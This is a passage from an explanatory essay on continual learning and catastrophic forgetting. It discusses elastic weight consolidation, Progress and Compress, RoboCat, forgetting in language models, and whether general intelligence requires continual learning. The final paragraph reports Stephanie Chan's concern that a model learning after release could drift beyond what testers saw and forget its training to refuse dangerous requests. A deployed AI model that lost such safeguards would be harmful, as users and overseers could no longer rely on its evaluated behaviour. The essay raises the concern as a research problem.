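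In another of their tests, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object and then trained on unrelated, scrambled pictures. Its score on the original five collapsed, but recovered almost fully after one more pass through the original pictures. This ability to recover faded only slowly as the network trained on more unrelated tasks. By Hadsell's requirement of fast recovery, the forgetting was much less serious than the collapse suggested. Tests that never return to an earlier task can therefore exaggerate how much a network has lost.

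#### Counting the first task twice

The original method has a mathematical flaw when there are three or more tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty after each task, anchored at the network's weights at that point. But the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that keeping both penalties counts A's data twice and favours the tasks learned earliest.

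The effect appears in the one-weight network, where *w* is 0.6 after training on A and B. The network then trains on a task C whose error doesn't depend on *w*. The penalty for A is 2(*w* − 1)² and the penalty for B is ½(*w* − 0.6)². Their sum is lowest at *w* = 0.92, so training on C moves the weight back towards A's optimum of 1. A's error falls from 0.32 to 0.01, while B's rises from 1.28 to 1.84.

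Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and adds up the importance values from all earlier tasks. In this example, the penalty is ½(4 + 1)(*w* − 0.6)², and *w* stays at 0.6. It also saves memory, because the program no longer stores a set of old weights for each task. Huszár adds that choosing λ carefully for each task can partly cancel the bias, which may be why it doesn't show up in experiments.

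### Progress and Compress

*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) uses Huszár's single penalty in a system that learns quickly and stays the same size. Hadsell was one of the paper's two senior authors. The system has two networks: a knowledge base that holds all the old skills and an active column that learns the current task.

In the progress phase, the program freezes the knowledge base and trains the active column on the new task, with no penalty for changing the column's weights. Lateral connections let the column use what the knowledge base has learned, as in a progressive network. In the compress phase, the program freezes the column and uses distillation to train the knowledge base to reproduce the column's outputs. A penalty limits changes to the knowledge base weights that matter most for old tasks. The column can then be used for the next task. Schwarz and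 colleagues compare the two phases to day and night, since sleep helps people consolidate memories.

The springs get their stiffness from a running sum. After task *k*, the program updates the total importance of each weight as

*F*<sub>total</sub> ← γ *F*<sub>total</sub> + *F*<sub>k</sub>

and it multiplies the total by γ again whenever it uses it as a penalty. The number γ is slightly below 1, so old tasks gradually lose their hold. With γ = 0.95, the first task's importance counts for only 8% of its original value by the time the network learns its fiftieth. With γ = 0.99, it still counts for 61%. The forgetting is deliberate, because a network of fixed size has to make room. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's importance values so that no task dominates just because its numbers are larger. The program needs to know when the task changes, but not which task it is.

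They tested the method on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, one alphabet at a time, and went through the whole series up to five times. The table shows average accuracy on all 50 at the end.

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |
| Progressive network | 86.5% | – | 108 million |
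| Fine-tuning | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| Elastic weight consolidation, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Elastic weight consolidation, running sum | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
| Progress and Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |

The progressive network was 19 times as large as 50 separate networks combined and slightly less accurate, so its lateral connections added parameters here without improving accuracy. Progress and Compress did best among the methods of fixed size, with about a ninth of the parameters of the separate networks. After one pass, though, it had no real lead over the running-sum version, because the two differed by much less than their results varied with the order of the alphabets. It did clearly better only when the alphabets were repeated. Even plain fine-tuning more than doubled its accuracy over five passes, which fits what Lesort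 and colleagues found about recurring data.

On Atari, the researchers measured how well an agent learned a new game after five others. The active column reached 128% of the score of an agent trained on that game alone, provided the program reset the column to random weights before each game. Fine-tuning reached 98%. Elastic weight consolidation reached 54%, or 57% with the running sum, because the accumulated penalties on changing weights left too little freedom to learn. In a set of similar mazes, by contrast, every method benefited from earlier learning. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review of later work, cites a broad comparison in which weight protection also breaks down as tasks become less compatible.

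The 128% is the active column's score before its skill is compressed into the knowledge base. After compression, the knowledge base did clearly better than competing methods on several of the six games, and about the same or slightly worse on the others. Schwarz and colleagues thus removed most of the conflict between old and new tasks from the learning phase, but it returns when old and new tasks have to share one set of weights.

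### Work after 2020

Two later papers that Hadsell co-authored are about transfer between tasks but don't use any of these methods. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) used the variations that Atari's designers built into Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, such as invisible aliens or a narrower paddle. There were 72 versions, including the basic games.

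The researchers trained an agent on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, then fine-tuned it separately on each variation for 10 million. The fine-tuned agent usually did better than both an agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps and the basic agent with no further training. But an agent first trained on another variation often transferred better, so the researchers recommended methods that accumulate knowledge from several versions.

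Their own experiment didn't do that. Every fine-tuned agent started from the basic game and learned one variation, and the researchers didn't report whether it could still play the basic game afterwards. The paper therefore measures forward transfer over a single step but doesn't measure forgetting.

The other paper, *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), returns to robots and describes one large network trained to control several kinds of arm. Hadsell was again among the senior authors. To teach RoboCat a new task, people steer an arm through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. Engineers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on these, and the copy practises the task about 10,000 times on average. The engineers then add the demonstrations and the recorded practice to all the earlier data and train a new version on everything.

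The new data improved the network in ways that are on Hadsell's list. In a smaller test, a network did better on all four tasks when it trained on the recorded practice as well as the demonstrations. Training on more tasks also improved performance on the original ones. The final version learned new tasks more easily than the first, with a success rate of 74% against 36% after 500 demonstrations of each task, according to Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023).

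RoboCat does not learn sequentially, however. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned copy may get worse at the original tasks, so they retrain on pooled data. The network does not learn while it controls a robot, and people decide when each round of data collection starts and stops. The paper demonstrates one round of this cycle.

RoboCat therefore fails Hadsell's requirements for the same reasons as a commercial model that engineers retrain from scratch. But it eases the problem that first drew her to the subject, the slowness of physical practice, because engineers can train on a recording as often as they like without the robot repeating the movement.

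## Does general intelligence require continual learning?

Hadsell's 2016 and 2017 papers treat the lack of continual learning as an obstacle to human-level intelligence or, in the words of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, a "key barrier" to AGI. Hadsell's slides go further and call continual learning a requisite. A good enough algorithm would remove the obstacle, but general intelligence would still require continual learning.

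Hadsell supports the claim that general intelligence requires continual learning by citing *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017). Demis Hassabis and his co-authors write that intelligent agents must be able to learn and remember many tasks over different timescales, and must therefore be able to master new tasks without forgetting old ones. This conclusion adds little to the premise. The citation is also not independent support, since Hassabis also co-authored the elastic weight consolidation paper.

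General intelligence could also require continual learning by definition. In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Learning throughout life is one of them, so a system without it wouldn't qualify, however capable it was. But we learn little from this definition about what such a system could do.

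A more informative question is whether a system that can't learn continually would fall short of people in other ways, for example as a scientist or an employee. The argument that it would depends on four premises: that a general agent meets tasks its training didn't cover, that it has to keep what it learns from them, that retraining on all the data isn't an adequate way to do this, and that long inputs and written notes aren't either.

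### Unforeseen tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that real-world tasks may come without labels, change unpredictably and not return for a long time. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation that needs updating.

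However, broad training can prepare a model for problems that nobody has solved before. In November 2026 a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that longstanding open problems were "dropping like flies". Two weeks later Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of Riemann's 1859 conjecture. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language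 for writing proofs that a computer can check.

These proofs don't conclusively test whether general intelligence requires continual learning, because it isn't established that the models' weights stayed fixed during the work. If they did, the models needed no lasting change to their knowledge to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes the same point more generally. A mathematician might learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model can still find new results in it, so continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal.

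But a proof is a single task with a clear end. Much human work depends on experience built up over years, so an agent might have to keep what it learns. The essay's author observes that someone who knows hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster and may come to understand earlier ones better. A system that started afresh each time would get neither benefit.

### How much language models forget

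The worse today's models forget, the harder it is for them to keep new learning. Large language models go through several rounds of training, starting with pretraining on a huge range of text. Later rounds teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The essay's author points out that this sequence couldn't work if each round wiped out what the model learned in the one before. The author thinks the field studied the wrong problems because it concentrated on small networks learning many tasks, whereas large pretrained networks forget much less.

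*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting for almost 30 combinations of model and training. It tracked each test question separately, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. A question counted as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a round of training and wrongly afterwards.

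They then subtracted the changes that guessing alone would produce. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions before training and 70% after. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it guesses right once for every three wrong guesses, so the 20% it got wrong before training implies that it guessed right on about 6.7% of all questions. By the researchers' formula, 30% of those lucky answers turn wrong on the second test, so about 2% of all questions would look forgotten through luck alone.

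Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than earlier continual learning research had suggested. Losses were greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models tended to forget less. Training base models to reason step by step also corrected many earlier mistakes in mathematics and logic, though Harmon and colleagues caution that such gains often come from better use of existing knowledge. Some losses were superficial. A model specialised for programming might answer a question about a president and then go on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

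The type of training may also matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers it is given, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially damaged them.

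They found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from those it would have given before. They measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a small test, they trained a network to respond to a handwritten even digit with any even number and to an odd digit with any odd number. With reinforcement learning, "2" counts as a correct answer to a picture of a 4, so the network can keep the even answers it already tends to give. Supervised labels may require one particular answer and force a bigger change.

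The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this test and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the digit labels that required the smallest possible change, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Staying close to the original model needs no old data, which fits Hadsell's requirement that a model learn with little access to earlier tasks. But reinforcement learning works with answers the model already sometimes gives, so it is a poor way to teach facts that are new to it. Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two types of training. However, they compared finished models trained on different data, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods and compared models that performed equally well on the new task.

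Language models can still lose earlier abilities when they learn a new language. *Made in Hungary* (2026) compares three models adapted to Hungarian with the models they started from. All three lost some earlier ability, although the developers of one had chosen a training method they expected to reduce forgetting.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a network facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then declined slowly and permanently.

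The researchers traced the collapse to all the network's internal representations shifting in one direction, towards the new answers. The shift hid the old facts without destroying the differences between them, and it shrank once the network had learned the new facts. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts accumulated and caused the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

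In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an artificial grammar. After pretraining a network on the whole grammar, they trained it further on sequences that used only some of the rules. The network soon stopped using the other rules in its output but could still interpret them in its input. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

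The two delays depend differently on η, the size of each training step. Halving η roughly doubles the time until the network stops using a rule, but quadruples the time until it can no longer interpret that rule. Luo and colleagues explain the slow loss as random drift. If *n* steps all go the same way, they cover *n*η, so the time to cover a given distance grows as 1/η. Random steps partly cancel and cover only about √*n* × η, so the time grows as 1/η². Pulling the weights towards their old values, as elastic weight consolidation does, delayed or prevented the loss.

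Forgetting is therefore a smaller obstacle for large language models than it was for the networks of 2016. But most of these experiments cover only one round of further training. An agent that learned something new every day for years would go through thousands of rounds, and gradual forgetting would have far longer to build up.

### Retraining on everything

Kirkpatrick and colleagues called storing and replaying all past experience impractical because the store grows with the number of tasks. Storage has turned out to be cheap, but computation is not. Suppose each task adds one unit of data and a company retrains from scratch after every task. A hundred tasks then require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of training, compared with 100 if the model could learn each task once and keep it. Retraining only after every tenth task reduces the total from 5,050 to 550.

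The cost is then bearable, but the model is out of date between retrainings. That may do little harm to its general knowledge, and RoboCat's engineers accepted the delay. It matters more for an assistant that should learn how one person or company works. The essay's author notes that updating weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and difficult, but expects it to become more feasible as smaller models come to perform as well as today's larger ones. For now, retraining is a reasonable substitute for continual learning only where the learning can wait for months and doesn't have to be personal.

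### Long inputs and notes

In-context learning is quick and needs no retraining, but it doesn't last. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mostly at Google, compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its current input, but reading that input doesn't change its weights.

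The comparison only partly supports the claim that general intelligence requires continual learning. People with this condition can still reason and hold a conversation, so they are still intelligent in the moment, but they struggle with anything that depends on remembering last week, such as learning a profession.

Notes can fill some of the gap. *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week, a problem a simple log would solve. The paper accepts that a system could in principle control such a memory well, but argues that storing experiences is different from learning from them. The log records when the robot watered the fern, but the robot still has to notice that plants near the window dry out faster and apply this to a plant it has never seen.

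A good language model could work that out from the log if the relevant entries fit in its input. But according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a model can't take in arbitrarily many notes or retrieved documents at once, and there is no universal method for applying a skill learned in one context to others.

The essay's author sees two ways forward. One is to combine existing techniques, so that the system writes notes, retrieves them when useful and occasionally distils them into its weights. The main obstacles may then be cost and engineering. If this worked, it would support Hadsell's claim, because the system would be learning continually, with notes as an intermediate step.

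The other approach is to remove the sharp boundary between what a model reads now and what it knows permanently. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Behrouz and colleagues designed a model called Hope on this principle. Some of its parts update often, so they adapt quickly but forget soon. Others update rarely and hold knowledge for longer, so the model can recover some of what the fast parts lose. The researchers report promising results in tests that include learning a new language and answering questions about new text.

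### Hassabis and Sutton

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that learning was "almost a defining feature" of AGI. He wanted models to do more than take in a user's data as input. Ideally, the model itself would change over time, but he said that the technique for this "has not been cracked yet". He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, possibly including continual learning, but allowed that scaling up existing methods might be enough.

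Hassabis's example of earlier success was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games from scratch. He acknowledged that it is a limited precedent because games are much easier than the real world. The rules of a game also stay the same, while the problem Hadsell describes includes changes of task.

Sutton objects to the term "continual learning". He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual" and that it is odd for the field to need a special name for it. He estimates that language models cover about a quarter of intelligence, whereas Hassabis is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of AGI. Neither position shows that an agent's weights must change. If the world is too big for any model, an agent needs to update what it knows, but it could store some of those updates in notes instead of its weights.

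Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, the method that replaces little-used units in a network. The Nature experiments with that method don't establish this, because they tested for loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

### Hadsell's talks since 2024

In a 2024 talk on the road to AGI, Hadsell looked back on how assumptions about it had changed. The ICLR abstract, *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, mentions reinforcement learning, distributed architectures and neural networks for science, but doesn't specify which assumptions she meant. In a 2026 talk, she deliberately chose subjects other than language models. According to the notes in *Frontier AI and the Future of Intelligence* (2026), she spoke about systems that match text with images and sound, weather forecasting, and simulated worlds that people can explore.

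At the Research and Applied AI Summit in 2026, Hadsell criticised the field for concentrating on language. Air Street Press reports that she said world models, which simulate an environment, can provide endlessly varied situations for training agents. DeepMind regards world models as central to reaching AGI.

World models may weaken the premise about unforeseen tasks, because an agent that has practised in many simulated worlds should meet fewer surprises in the real one. Sutton and Javed doubt this approach because they think any simulator is far simpler than the world, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". World models also don't remove the need for continual learning, because an agent that moved through an endless series of simulated worlds would still have to remember what it learned in the earlier ones.

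The published accounts of these talks don't mention continual learning, but they are only summaries and the talks were about other subjects, so the omission isn't evidence that Hadsell has changed her mind. In Air Street Press' *Announcing Raia Hadsell (Google DeepMind) at RAAIS 2026*, the summit's organisers still introduced her through her work on forgetting and described forgetting as one of the deepest obstacles to AI that improves over time.

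Solving continual learning would create a problem for safety. In the abstract of her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. A company might test and release a model in March, and by June the model could have learned things from its users that no tester had seen. It might also have forgotten its training to refuse dangerous requests, just as it could forget anything else it had learned earlier. Chan suggests that research on catastrophic forgetting could be a starting point for solutions. Neither Hadsell's slides nor the accounts of her recent talks address the problem.
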